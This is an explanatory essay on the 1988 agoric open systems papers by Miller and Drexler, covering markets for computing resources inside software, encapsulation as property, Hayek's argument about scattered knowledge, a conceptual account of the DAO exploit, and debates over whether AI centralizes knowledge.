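# Agoric open systems: the 1988 proposal for markets inside software

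## What the 1988 papers proposed

An agoric system is a software system in which programs own computing resources and trade them with one another in a market. The word comes from *agora*, the Greek term for a meeting and market place. Mark S. Miller and K. Eric Drexler introduced it in three 1988 papers. They proposed that programs should pay for the processor time and storage they use, charge one another for services, and pass the charges on until they reach the person who wanted the work done. They had no working market of this kind to report on, and the papers present a definition, a set of algorithms and a long argument, much of it from economics, that large computer systems would come to need one.

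### Programs that share machines

The basic unit of the proposal is the object, a piece of software that keeps its own data private and interacts with other software only by sending and receiving messages. One object might ask another for the strength of a certain steel. The second might calculate the figure or look it up before replying, and the first cannot see which it did. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, used the word "object" more broadly than most programmers did, to cover anything from a few lines of code to a large running program such as a database or an expert system (a program that applies rules of thumb from human specialists).

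Objects need processor time, and a part of the operating system called the scheduler decides which program runs next and for how long. A common kind, the round-robin scheduler, gives every program the same short slice of time in turn. This works well enough when one person owns all the programs. But suppose ten owners share a processor and each runs one program, so that each gets a tenth of the time. Without breaking any rule, one of the programs can start ten copies of itself. Its owner then has eleven of the twenty programs and 55% of the time, while the other nine owners drop from 10% to 5% each. Miller and Drexler described a processor under such a scheduler as a commons, and expected it to be overused, as other commons had been, once its users had different interests.

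Objects also need storage, which the system has to recover when programs stop using them. Garbage collection does this automatically by following references outward from whatever is in use and freeing the storage of any object it cannot reach. This is routine on one machine, but *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) describes a case where it is difficult. Each object in a ring sits on a different company's machine and holds a reference to the next, and nobody has any further use for any of them. Within each company, the local object appears to be in use because an outside object refers to it. An earlier method would move all the objects onto one machine, where the system could see that nothing else refers to the ring. But that would put one company's programs and data on another company's machine, and if the companies don't trust each other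 enough to allow this, the storage is not freed. More generally, someone whose reference ties up another person's storage has no reason to drop it, since only the other person loses the space.

These cases are hard because the programs serve different owners. Miller and Drexler were writing about open systems, which are distributed across many machines and made up of programs that different parties write, own and change for their own purposes. They cited the computer scientist Carl Hewitt for the term and also drew on his work on message-passing programs.

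A single programmer could plan everything an early computer did, so central control of its time and memory was the natural way to run it. By the mid-1980s there were millions of personal computers, and more and more of them were connected by local networks, telephone lines and satellites. There were also new parallel machines, each good at different things. A job might run far better on one machine than on another, or might be able to wait until night, and usually only the person who wrote the program would know. Miller and Drexler thought that fixed, general rules in an operating system were "doomed to gross inefficiency" under these conditions, because knowledge of what each job needs is scattered among thousands of programmers. They took this argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek.

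Miller and Drexler were mostly forecasting a need for markets in software. They remarked that most computing equipment sat idle most of the time, but they didn't measure waste on any real network. They also admitted that programmers had so far felt no pressing need for markets. Better programming tools, they explained, had let one person, or a small team whose members trusted each other, build ever larger programs without them. The big research networks also served universities and government, where people who wrote useful software were already rewarded with reputation.

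### The authors and the three papers

Miller worked at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center. Drexler was at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and was a visiting scholar at Stanford; he had already published *Engines of Creation* (1986), his book on nanotechnology, the use of molecule-sized machines to build things. They dated their work on computational markets to 1983 and said they first encountered many of its central ideas while working on Xanadu, a project for publishing linked documents. They thanked an unusual group of people for a computer science paper, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two of the founders of artificial intelligence, and the economist Milton Friedman. They credited several people for the ideas behind the work, "most especially" Hayek.

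All three papers appeared in *The Ecology of Computation*, a 1988 book edited by Bernardo Huberman and published by North-Holland, an Elsevier imprint. The book also included chapters by Barbara Liskov on a programming language that could cope with machine failures, Richard Rashid on the Mach operating system, and Thomas Malone and colleagues on Enterprise, a system in which office workstations bid for one another's tasks.

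*Markets and Computation* makes the general case for markets inside software. It sets out what a computer system must guarantee before its programs can trade, then describes how simple programs might leave negotiation to specialised ones, how authors might earn money each time somebody uses their software, and why nobody had yet built such a system. Its largest claim concerns artificial intelligence. Miller and Drexler argued that as many people added knowledge to such a market in the form of services for sale, the market as a whole would behave more and more intelligently, even if none of its parts did.

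Miller and Drexler did not claim to be the first to put a price on computing. In Ivan Sutherland's earlier paper-based scheme, users bid for blocks of computer time with tokens they received according to their priority, but they could not trade the tokens or lower a bid. The Enterprise system used bidding without prices. A job generally went to whichever machine gave the earliest estimated finish time, and the design assumed that all the machines served the same goal. Miller and Drexler complained that most earlier work used the market as a metaphor but left out the buying and selling.

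*Incentive Engineering*, on which Drexler is the first author, contains the algorithms and explains how such a market could start. A new market has to allocate processor time and storage at meaningful prices before it has any sophisticated traders. Drexler and Miller proposed the initial market strategy, a simple default rule for buying or selling that every program can follow from the first day. The defaults must let ordinary programs run reliably, so that any process with enough money eventually gets the processor and no storage disappears while a paying user still depends on it. They must also produce prices that reflect real costs, so that later, more sophisticated programs can base their decisions on them. The default for processor time is an auction, and storage is allocated through a system of rents.

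Drexler and Miller compared these rules to scaffolding and expected most of them to be replaced. They called what they had shown a proof of concept, "or at least evidence-of-concept". *Incentive Engineering* includes code for the most intricate of the algorithms, with a note that the code "has not been run". They also said that some of the algorithms would have too much overhead to be worth using on small objects.

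In the third paper, *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) asked more generally which kinds of evolving system tend to produce useful behaviour that nobody designed. Their simplest case was the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 points each, and if both defect they get 1 each; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In any single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does. But Axelrod had programs play each other over about 200 rounds, and the winner was a very simple program, TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

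Miller and Drexler ran a small simulation with three strategies: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and TIT FOR TAT. The more points a strategy earned, the more copies of it there were in the next generation. The population began with mostly unconditional cooperators, and the defectors multiplied at first. But they used up the cooperators they exploited, and TIT FOR TAT then drove the defectors to extinction. Miller and Drexler concluded that the rules of a system decide which strategies last in it, so a designer who chooses the rules can have some influence over behaviour that nobody has planned.

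*Comparative Ecology* compares nature with markets. In nature an animal can take what it needs by force, and evolution rewards what the paper calls teeth and armor. In a market where theft is impossible, the only way to get something from another party is to offer something in return, and the strategy that lasts is to be productive as a seller and wary as a buyer. The comparison deserves some caution, because it sets nature as it is beside an idealised market without theft. The paper acknowledges that fraud and monopoly remain possible even there, and it offers many of its points as "initial hypotheses to be tested". It recommends testing them as Axelrod did, by running a system and letting outsiders enter their own programs.

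### Following one paid request

*Markets and Computation* formally defines an agoric system as "a software system using market mechanisms", built on foundations that let objects protect and exchange information, access and resources. Information means an object's contents, which no other object can read or alter directly. Access means the ability to send messages to a particular object, which another object can get only in controlled ways, such as receiving it from one that already has it. Good programming practice in the 1980s already partly protected information and access. Resources include processor time and storage. Under the proposal, each object would pay for the resources it used and could buy and sell them, which programming languages did not provide for.

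Miller and Drexler sketched the resulting flow of money in one paragraph, without numbers. The numbers below are made up to show the arithmetic.

An engineer has drawn a bracket and wants to know what load it will bear. Her drawing program sends a request to a stress-analysis program, which in turn queries a database of material strengths. Each of the three runs on somebody else's machine.

| Object | Pays for machine time | Pays to other objects | Adds as royalty | Charges |
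|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 1 cent | 0 | 1 cent | 2 cents |
| Stress-analysis program | 6 cents | 2 cents | 3 cents | 11 cents |
| Drawing program | 1 cent | 11 cents | 0 | 12 cents |

The engineer pays 12 cents, of which 8 cents go to the owners of the machines and 4 cents to the owners of the database and the analysis program. She does not need to know that the database exists.

Objects pay for work through expense accounts. The papers call an object that uses another a client, and the object it uses a consultant. When a client sends a request, it includes access to an account, and the consultant pays for its work from that account. If the consultant needs help from a third object, it passes the same access along. By default, this only covers costs. A consultant that charges a royalty can draw its full price from the client's account and pay for its computing from its own account.

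A client can also limit what it spends by opening a new account for the request and putting a fixed sum in it. If the drawing program put in 10 cents, the analysis program could come up a cent short, and the work might stop before it produced an answer. To guard against this, a consultant that knows how much it needs can move that sum into a separate account before it starts.

The 1988 designs mostly use simpler arrangements than escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. Later summaries of the proposal sometimes mention escrow. An expense account is the client's own fund, which the consultant can draw on. A program bidding for storage sends a deposit to cover the handling of its bid. Once it has the space, it pays rent in advance, plus a further deposit towards the cost of clearing the space afterwards. These payments go to the seller or the seller's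 auction house. The 1988 proposal comes closest to escrow in suggesting that a new program with no reputation could post a cash bond to guarantee good work, provided both sides trusted a third party to hold the money and judge the result.

If the engineer owns all three machines, the database and the analysis program, the 12 cents she pays come back to her. (If other people owned the two programs, she would lose the 4 cents of royalties.) Circulating the money makes nobody richer, and keeping track of it uses some computing, but it gives the owner information. The accounts show that half the bill went on running the analysis, and a program can compare those 6 cents with the price of the memory needed to keep the result for next time. Miller and Drexler were cautious about this benefit, writing that the circulating currency would provide information that helps to coordinate the work, "one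 hopes".

Miller and Drexler knew that the idea might sound like a step backwards. Many of their readers would have remembered time-sharing, when people used a central computer through terminals and had to beg for computer time to edit a document late at night. Miller and Drexler replied that the cost of computers had fallen and would keep falling, that accounting for a computation adds no expense beyond the overhead, and that they did not want to make people pay for computer time. An idle personal computer might even earn its owner some money by working for others. They thought that the overhead could be small, though not for every object, and acknowledged that below a certain size of transaction the overhead of even the simplest bookkeeping would outweigh its benefits.

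## Encapsulation as a form of property

Programs can trade only if each has something that the others cannot take. Miller and Drexler thought that programmers had already provided most of this protection, for reasons unrelated to trade. They wrote in *Markets and Computation* that computer science had "reinvented the notion of property rights" by stopping the parts of a program from altering each other's data.

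### Hayek's sentence, rewritten for objects

Miller and Drexler compared the first programs to Robinson Crusoe alone on his island, because a single mind could plan everything they did. Larger programs had many routines working on the same data, and errors appeared when one routine changed something that another relied on. Suppose a drawing program keeps a list of parts, and one routine records that the bracket is the seventh item. Another routine then sorts the list alphabetically. The seventh item is now a bolt, and the first routine reports the bolt's weight as the bracket's. Neither programmer could find the mistake by reading only their own routine.

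Encapsulation prevents this kind of error by guaranteeing that no object can read, alter or use what belongs to another without its permission. The list becomes an object with private data, and other routines can only send it messages, such as a request for the bracket. Its author can then sort or replace the list without checking whether other routines depend on its order.

To describe this, Miller and Drexler rewrote a sentence from Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), a defence of individual freedom under general laws.

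| | Hayek, on law | *Markets and Computation*, on software |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the protected area | "each individual" | "each object" |
| What it is | "a known range" for decisions | "a known space" for decisions |
| Whose knowledge it puts to use | the individual's | the programmer's |
| What makes the facts reliable | "The law" | "Encapsulation" |

In Hayek's sentence, the same person has the protected range, the knowledge and the decision to make, but the new version gives the protected range to the object and the knowledge to the programmer. This fits ordinary programming well enough, since an object there mainly protects its programmer's decisions from other programmers. Hayek went on to write that the law tells a person which consequences of his actions he must take into account or answer for, but the borrowed passage stops before this point, and encapsulation has no counterpart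 to it.

The legal scholar Henry Smith (2024) describes property law as dividing the world into modular "things", which people can deal with partly in isolation from their surroundings. He credits this separation with encouraging specialisation and investment, much as a programmer might credit modular code. But he says it also leads people to favour the parts of the system from which they gain, at the expense of the rest, so property law needs further rules to restrain them.

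Until 1988, programmers had protected modules only to make planning easier. Property also gives owners a reason to work by letting them keep the results, and Miller and Drexler expected encapsulation to do the same in a software market. Secrecy would matter more in such a market, because reading another object's private data could mean stealing a product, not just causing a bug.

### What an object can own

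An agoric system extends this protection to information, access and resources. An object can gain access to another in only three ways: by receiving it from its creator when it is created, by receiving it in a message from an object that already has it, or by creating the other object itself. Programmers call this capability security, and several operating systems and languages of the time already used it.

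The new part of the proposal was to treat resources, such as blocks of memory and slices of processor time, as property. Information and access are unusual kinds of property because whoever gives them to others also keeps them. If the database sends out the strength of a steel, both parties have the figure, and if an object passes on its access to the database, both objects can use it. But only one program can use a given slice of processor time, so an owner that transfers a slice loses it. A slice can therefore be sold in the ordinary sense, much like land or fuel.

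No programming language for open systems yet let programs trade processor time, but Miller and Drexler pointed to an operating-system design by Yeshayahu Artsy. Its protected core only records who owns each resource and checks ownership at each use. Programs outside the core would set the schedule by trading time slices among themselves. The design did not yet extend to a network of machines.

A program with a deadline might need 20 milliseconds of processor time at any point in the next second. Miller and Drexler suggested selling this as a separate right, which should cost less than a slice at a fixed moment because the seller can fit other customers around it.

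### The processor as a commons

Nobody owns processor time under a round-robin scheduler, so anyone can take more of it by starting more processes (running programs). *Markets and Computation* treats this as a failure to encapsulate resources, just as shared data is a failure to encapsulate information.

Suppose that four owners share a processor and run five processes each. Suppose also that every process uses up half a percent of the machine's time on upkeep, such as dividing the work and putting the results back together. Owner A now considers splitting her work among ten processes. (The figures are invented.)

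| Who doubles | Processes | Time left for useful work | A's share | Each other owner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 90% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Only A | 25 | 87.5% | 35% | 17.5% |
| Everyone except A | 35 | 82.5% | 11.8% | 23.6% |
| Everyone | 40 | 80% | 20% | 20% |

Doubling takes A from 22.5% to 35% if the others stay as they are, and from 11.8% to 20% if they double too. She gains either way, and so does each of the others, but when all four double, they are all worse off than at the start. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with four players. A second round of doubling would bring them down to 15% each.

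If each owner has a quarter of the time slices, A can still run ten processes, but they have to share her quarter. The extra overhead comes out of her time, so the other three owners lose nothing. To get more time, she has to buy it from one of them.

A simpler remedy would be a quota that gives each owner a quarter of the machine, however many processes he runs. The operator could do this without introducing money, and it would stop A from taking time from the others. But it wouldn't move time to whoever needs it most at a given moment, and if the operator asked the owners how much they needed, each would have a reason to exaggerate. So the example makes a stronger case for protecting each owner's share than for letting the owners trade.

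Owning processor slices also doesn't cover every effect that programs have on each other. Programs that take turns on a processor usually share its cache, a small, fast memory, and one program can push another's data out of it. The program that lost its data then runs more slowly, even though it has received every slice it paid for. *Comparative Ecology* suggests that computing needs no commons at all, because processor time, storage and communication can all have owners. That seems right only if the designers identify every resource that programs can use up at each other's expense, which is the same boundary problem that Smith describes in the law.

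### Price as the interface for cost

Miller and Drexler separated a program's competence from its performance. Competence is what the program can do given enough time and memory, including whether it ever finishes. Performance is how much time and memory it uses. Programmers already had a good way to deal with competence in large systems. An object's message protocol, the requests it accepts and the replies it gives, lets other people use the object without studying its code. Programmers had nothing similar for performance.

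The steel database uses the same protocol whether it looks up a figure or calculates it, though the calculation might take a thousand times as much processor time. Under round-robin scheduling, the only difference for the caller is a delay, and it's hard to tell whether the cause is a slow database or a crowded machine. A job that needs 15 seconds of processor time takes 60 seconds if its owner has a quarter of the machine. If another owner's extra processes cut that share to a fifth, the same code takes 75 seconds.

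Miller and Drexler proposed price as the missing interface and called the result performance modularity. The database charges 2 cents, and a caller can plan on that price without knowing how the database works. If its author finds a faster method and lowers the price to 1.5 cents, the stress-analysis program can query it more often.

A price is a looser interface than a protocol. It includes any royalty and rises when other people want the same machine, so it measures what the buyer has to give up and only roughly how much work the request takes. What the buyer gives up is more useful than the amount of work for deciding whether a request is worth making. But a single price leaves out delay, which is also part of performance. A caller in a hurry also needs a promise about time, which is harder to enforce than a price.

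### Owners that want nothing, and goods that copy

Encapsulation protects information only while its owner keeps it private. Once someone has sold a piece of knowledge, it tends to spread without earning its creator anything more, which Miller and Drexler recognised as the copying problem. They therefore preferred that objects sell services based on their knowledge and keep the knowledge itself private. A database, for example, would sell single answers but never the whole table.

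Encapsulation helps less when the answers are the product. If a database covers 500 steels and charges 2 cents a query, a customer can ask about every steel, store the answers and have a complete copy for 10 dollars. All 500 exchanges are voluntary, and encapsulation does not forbid the customer to resell the answers, though a contract might. A stress-analysis program is safer because its customers could hardly ask about every possible bracket.

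Hayek valued private property because it protects people from coercion by others. Miller and Drexler made no such claim for software, where the owners are programs, and wrote that there is no moral argument for the "freedom, dignity, and autonomy of simple programs". They listed the fact that participants are not hurt when they go broke as an advantage of computational markets. Their case for property inside a computer therefore depends entirely on its results for the people who use the computer, and a designer who found a better arrangement could take a program's property away without wronging it.

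*Comparative Ecology* argues that incentives can work even on programs that own property but want nothing, because the market selects among them. Programs that earn more than they spend stay in the market and the others run out of money, so the survivors behave as if they wanted profit. This is reasonable, but it depends on bad programs having had time to fail. In a new market, the incentives would have to work mostly through the human owners.

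### Rules that cannot be broken

Encapsulation makes theft impossible, whereas a law against theft threatens a punishment and some people steal anyway. *Comparative Ecology* calls human property rights "post-enforced" and encapsulation "pre-enforced", and compares stealing in an encapsulated system to travelling faster than light. If encapsulation works, nobody has to detect thefts or catch thieves.

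Encapsulation is only as secure as the layer beneath it. Miller and Drexler explained that a secure language running on top of an insecure one protects its own objects from each other, but a program written in the insecure language can ignore the rules and alter any of them. The person who runs the machine has similar power unless special hardware keeps him out. Hayek held that only an authority with the necessary power can assure people of a protected sphere, and in software that authority is whoever controls the lowest layer. *Comparative Ecology* therefore seems to go too far in claiming that encapsulation does away with the old problem of who will watch the watchers.

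Rules can permit unintended losses even when everyone follows them. The best-known case is the DAO, an investment fund that existed as a program on Ethereum. Ethereum is a network whose computers all run the same programs and keep the same record of who owns its currency, ether. In the spring of 2016 the fund collected ether worth about $150 million. Under its published terms, the code took precedence over any description of it. On 17 June someone began to drain the fund and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million.

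In a simplified version of the attack, an investor with 100 ether in the fund requests a withdrawal. The fund's program checks the balance, sends the 100 ether and only then sets the balance to zero. But on Ethereum, a payment to a program can also start that program running, and the attacker's program then requests the money again. The recorded balance is still 100, so the fund sends another 100. The attacker repeated this many times.

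The fund's own code made every payment, in reply to messages that its rules allowed, and the attacker never touched its private data. So encapsulation can work perfectly and still leave an owner exposed to mistakes in his own program. In July most of the network adopted new software that moved the ether to an account from which investors could reclaim it. The people who controlled the lowest layer had therefore changed who owned the ether. A minority refused the change, arguing that the rules should stand as written, and continued the old record under the name Ethereum Classic.

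Setting the balance to zero before paying would have prevented this loss, so the case doesn't show that such losses are unavoidable. It also didn't test the 1988 design, and it is poor evidence for courts, because no court ordered the money back. It does fit a distinction that Miller and Drexler had drawn. They thought that simple local rules could stop theft, but that stopping fraud would require a system to understand every promise its programs could make to each other. The DAO attacker made no false promise, so fraud may be the wrong word, but the difficulty is much the same. A general rule can't separate the withdrawals that the fund's programmers intended from the ones they didn't, because the code is the system's only statement of their intentions.

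Hayek partly supports both sides of the dispute. He wanted general rules to apply even when the result in a particular case seems bad, which is close to what the minority argued. He also wanted the law to prevent deception, for the same reasons that it prevents coercion.

### Property without courts

Whether control over a resource counts as property depends partly on the definition of property. Smith (2023), in *Entitlements to Things in a Complex World*, observes that economists often treat ownership as a bundle of separate rights and powers, and objects that this view pays too little attention to how the parts fit together. On the bundle view, an object's control over its memory is a small bundle. Hayek thought that no definition of property was natural and that only experience could show which rights it should include.

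Hayek also quotes a more useful test, David Hume's three fundamental laws: stable possession, transfer by consent and the performance of promises. Encapsulation provides the first more reliably than any legal system, as long as the layer beneath is sound. It also provides the second, but it does very little for the third, and Hayek considered people's contractual rights as important to their plans as anything they own.

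The right to 20 milliseconds at some point in the next second is already a promise. Miller and Drexler wrote that an "honest seller" would not commit himself to slices he might be unable to get, but encapsulation does not stop a dishonest one from doing so. Their partial remedies were damage to reputation, which would hurt a seller who cared about future business, and a cash bond, which could cover the loss. But whoever decides when the bond is forfeit acts partly as a court, and *Comparative Ecology* acknowledges that legal mechanisms of this kind were not available inside computers.

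Encapsulation also does not provide for liability. If the stress-analysis program gives the wrong load and the bracket breaks, encapsulation guarantees at most that no other program tampered with the calculation. The engineer might have a claim for the damage against the program's human owner under ordinary law, since Miller and Drexler wanted their market to use real money and include people. Inside the machine, encapsulation provides secure possession and a right of transfer. That may be enough for programs that exchange things on the spot, but anyone who relies on a promise needs a bond or a court with authority over the people behind the programs.

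## Prices as a way to use scattered knowledge

Ownership settles who may use a slice of processor time, but not which program would make the best use of it. An operating system could decide that by a fixed rule. Miller and Drexler thought that programs trading at market prices would decide it better once a system had grown large, and they took most of their reasons from Hayek. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

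1. Many programmers and programs each hold a small part of the knowledge of what every program needs and what it could do without.
2. No central scheduler can collect this knowledge in time to use it.
3. Prices pass on the part that each decision requires.
4. An object that earns more than it spends adds value, as the rest of the system judges value.
5. Beyond some size, therefore, a system that allocates resources by price will do better than one that follows fixed rules.

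### What Hayek thought prices do

The argument began as a dispute about socialism. In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist government could not plan production sensibly, because without private owners of machines and materials there would be no market prices to show what these things were worth. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set the prices itself, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. Hayek turned the dispute into a question about how to use knowledge scattered among many people.

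Hayek's *Economics and knowledge* (1937) described equilibrium as a state in which people's separate plans fit together. Brickmakers, plumbers and people saving for a home all prepare for some number of new houses, and they can all carry out their plans only if the numbers match. Economists usually assumed that everyone knew the relevant facts. Hayek asked how people learn them, and admitted that economists were still "pretty much in the dark" about it.

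Hayek gave part of an answer eight years later, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He conceded that a panel of experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, but argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by knowing which cargo ships would otherwise sail half empty. Statistics leave such facts out, because statisticians must lump together things that differ in location and quality. A planner therefore has to leave the decision to the "man on the spot".

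That man also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices supply that knowledge. Suppose tin becomes scarce because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. Tin users don't need to know the reason. The price rises, they use less tin, and the makers of substitutes get more orders.

Something similar could happen with computer memory. Suppose that the stress-analysis program spends 6 cents of machine time on a calculation that customers request twice an hour. Keeping the result in memory saves 12 cents an hour, so the program should keep it if the memory rents for 10 cents an hour and delete it if the rent rises to 15. The program needs only the rent, and it makes no difference whether the rent rose because a machine failed or because a new customer arrived. (The figures are invented, but the rule is from *Markets and Computation*.)

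Hayek's *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), the English translation of a 1968 lecture, added that competition reveals facts that nobody knew beforehand. A high price shows people where it is worth looking. Miller and Drexler quoted his remark that prices mainly guide people in "not so much how to act, but what to do". This suited their purpose because a program does not work harder for money, but its owner or its own code can use prices to choose between tasks.

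### Two machines and two jobs

*Markets and Computation* includes one small case in which prices would work better than the fixed rule used by Enterprise, a system by Malone and his colleagues. Enterprise usually gives a job to the machine with the earliest estimated finish. Each machine's estimate reflects its own speed and workload, so Enterprise already uses some scattered knowledge. But the estimates don't account for what other tasks would lose if this job took the machine.

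Suppose a network has two VAX minicomputers, a 780 and a slower 750. The 780 also has an array processor, an attachment that speeds up arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Two jobs are waiting: a high-priority theorem prover, which searches for mathematical proofs, and a lower-priority simulation of fluid flow. Both would run faster on the 780, but the simulation would gain far more because it can use the array processor. Miller and Drexler gave no figures, so the ones below are illustrative. They show how many cents each job's owner would pay to run it on each machine.

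| Job | Value on the 780 | Value on the 750 | Loss from using the 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Simulation | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Under Enterprise's rules, both jobs try for the 780, and the theorem prover gets it because it has higher priority. The total value is 12 + 1 = 13. If the jobs swapped machines, the total would be 9 + 10 = 19.

The owners will choose this better arrangement for themselves if the 780 costs between 3 and 9 cents more than the 750. If the 780 costs 7 cents and the 750 costs 2, for example, the theorem prover's owner would gain 5 cents from the 780 and 7 from the 750, so he takes the 750. The simulation's owner would gain 3 cents from the 780 and lose 1 on the 750, so she takes the 780. Both would want the 780 if the gap were less than 3 cents, and both would want the 750 if it were more than 9.

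Trade can also correct a bad initial assignment of programs to machines. If the theorem prover is already running on the 780, the simulation's owner could pay 5 cents for it to move. His total rises from 12 to 14, and hers from 1 to 5.

A central scheduler that knew all four values could also reach 19 by comparing the two possible assignments. The example is therefore good evidence against ranking jobs by priority, since a priority reflects how important a job is but not how much its value depends on the machine. It is weaker evidence against central scheduling in general. But the scheduler would have to ask the owners for their values, and the theorem prover's owner could keep the 780 without paying anything by claiming that the 750 was worth only 1 cent to him. Under the prices above, he would have to pay 5 cents extra for an advantage worth 3.

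Owners can still have reasons to mislead each other when they bargain. If there are only two, one might hold out for 8 cents while the other refuses to offer more than 4, and a swap that would have helped both would fail. Competition from other buyers and sellers makes this less likely.

According to *Markets and Computation*, Malone accepted that Enterprise might benefit from prices. He disagreed with Miller and Drexler more about trust. Malone thought programmers could simply write programs that don't take advantage of one another. Miller and Drexler agreed this might work for programs by one person or team, but not in an open system. So on a network with a single owner, a scheduler might well collect honest values and get to 19 without any payments.

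### Knowledge that a scheduler could copy

Hayek was writing about people, who often can't put what they know into words. In his 1968 lecture, he described much of this knowledge as an ability to notice certain conditions, which nobody could report in full to a government agency. A program, by contrast, consists entirely of written instructions. A scheduler could copy, study or test the program. It could also keep records of past runs. If a job has used the same amount of memory on each of the last 50 nights, it will probably use that amount tonight.

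Some of this knowledge would still be hard to get. Owners who sell a program's services have good reason to keep the code private. Even with the code, a scheduler can't always tell how long the program will run. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. But records of past runs may give good estimates for ordinary programs.

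The code also doesn't contain the value of the result to the person who asked for it. The engineer with the bracket may need her answer before a four o'clock meeting or not until next week, but the analysis program and the amount of work are the same either way. The objection from copying is therefore strong where a scheduler only needs to predict what a program will use, but much weaker where the scheduler has to decide who should get a crowded machine, because that requires comparing how much different people would lose by waiting.

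### Lange's computer

Lange returned to the dispute in a 1967 essay. He had once proposed that planners find the right prices by trial and error, but he now thought an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as an old computing device, slow and prone to swings. He still saw a role for it, since some problems might be too large for any computer and planners would need to check their forecasts against actual sales. Cockshott and Cottrell (1997), who also defend planning, have proposed their own algorithm for short- and medium-term plans.

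Hayek's case had always rested on more than the difficulty of the arithmetic. He wrote in 1945 that if a planner had all the relevant information, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". In 1968 he conceded that an economy could produce more than a market does if all the knowledge that anyone had could go into one computer. He and Lange therefore agreed about more than it may seem, and their dispute was over whether anyone could ever get the numbers for Lange's equations into the computer.

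Lange's position is easier to defend for a computer network than for a country, because much of the information is already in digital form. Miller and Drexler discussed a program by Harris, Yu and Harris that schedules factory orders by simulating a market. It could schedule an order with 150 processing steps over 90 resources in less than a minute. The prices in this program are numbers in one central calculation, and nobody pays them. Their usefulness fits Hayek's view that even a single mind with complete information would need such an index for each scarce resource. But the program works only with the preferences it has received. Miller and Drexler called it a market simulation, which might serve as a cheap scheduling service inside a real market.

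Central schedulers also have to cope with delay. A signal takes at least 20 milliseconds to travel from California to New York, and a processor can switch between jobs several times while it waits. But prices take just as long to travel, and late prices can make a market unstable. The delay is a good reason to make quick decisions locally, but it doesn't show that they should be based on prices, because each machine could have its own scheduler with fixed rules.

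### Whether AI makes local knowledge easier to centralize

Lange's computer could process numbers but had no way to collect what the man on the spot knew. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that advanced AI could change this. They model a firm with a headquarters and local managers, such as a café chain. If a manager's knowledge cannot be transferred, the firm does better when she owns the café's equipment, which is a formal version of Hayek's conclusion. Ownership gives her more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she could use that knowledge even if she fell out with headquarters.

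AI affects the model in two ways. It can turn a manager's know-how into data that headquarters can copy, and it lets headquarters process information about more cafés. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and let α be the share of the uncoordinated return that she could get without headquarters. In the model with two managers and transferable knowledge, central ownership is sure to produce more if

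λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the return by more than 60%. With ten managers and a headquarters that can handle only five of the cafés, λ has to exceed about 2.5. If AI lets headquarters handle all ten, the threshold falls to about 1.24. Central ownership may also be better below these thresholds, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields had a computer system that determined when each shop should mix dough, bake and call in extra staff. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each store would stock. Hayek expected such decisions to stay local. But each company could order its own shops to report information. A competitor would have no duty to do so, and neither would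 the owner of a program in an open system.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that headquarters has tacit knowledge too, for example about marketing and supply chains. If AI makes that knowledge transferable, a café owner might no longer need the chain. In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, a Khaleej Times column, the economist Daron Acemoglu writes that, on Hayek's view, not even an all-powerful language model could deal with dispersed knowledge. But he adds that markets may not keep the use of information decentralized either, because a few large corporations lead AI development and their business is to centralize information.

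Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some limits to remain. Rare situations leave little data, some preferences are too peculiar to predict, and contracts can't cover every event, even when all the parties are machines. If they are right about the general direction, more computing will take place inside large organizations, where a central scheduler can get truthful information. The 1988 argument would then apply in fewer places, although it would still hold between organizations that don't trust each other with their data.

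### How much the traders have to communicate

Hayek admired how little each person needs to know to respond correctly to a price, and later economists worked out the amount. They usually assume that traders each know their own preferences and that goods can be divided as finely as people like. Suppose there are 100 traders and 10 goods besides money. A market outcome consists of 10 prices and the amount of each good that every trader buys or sells. Since the trades have to balance, the amounts for 99 traders determine those of the last one. Describing the outcome therefore takes 10 prices and 990 amounts, or 1,000 numbers.

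An outcome is efficient if no change could benefit one trader without hurting another. In the 1970s Leonid Hurwicz, and separately Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, showed that no method can reliably reach an efficient outcome with fewer numbers than a competitive market uses, given some technical conditions that stop anyone from packing several numbers into one. James Jordan (1982), in *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, proved that the competitive market is essentially the only method that needs so few numbers to reach an efficient outcome while leaving no trader worse off than before.

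These theorems support the third premise, but they cover only how many numbers are needed to confirm that a set of prices and trades works, not how many rounds of bidding are needed to find it. Hayek had said in 1937 that economists understood little about that process. The theorems also assume that people value each extra unit of a good less than the one before. Computing often violates this assumption, because a program may be useless with half the memory it needs.

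Suppose that two processors are for sale. One job needs both at the same time, and its owner would pay 10 cents for the pair but nothing for one alone. Another job needs only one processor, and its owner would pay 7 cents for either. The first job should get the pair, since 10 is more than 7. But if the processors are priced separately, each has to cost at least 7 cents to keep the second owner from buying it, so the pair costs at least 14 cents, which is more than the first owner would pay. A special price for the pair solves this problem. If one processor costs 7.5 cents and the pair costs 9 cents, the first owner buys the pair and the second buys nothing.

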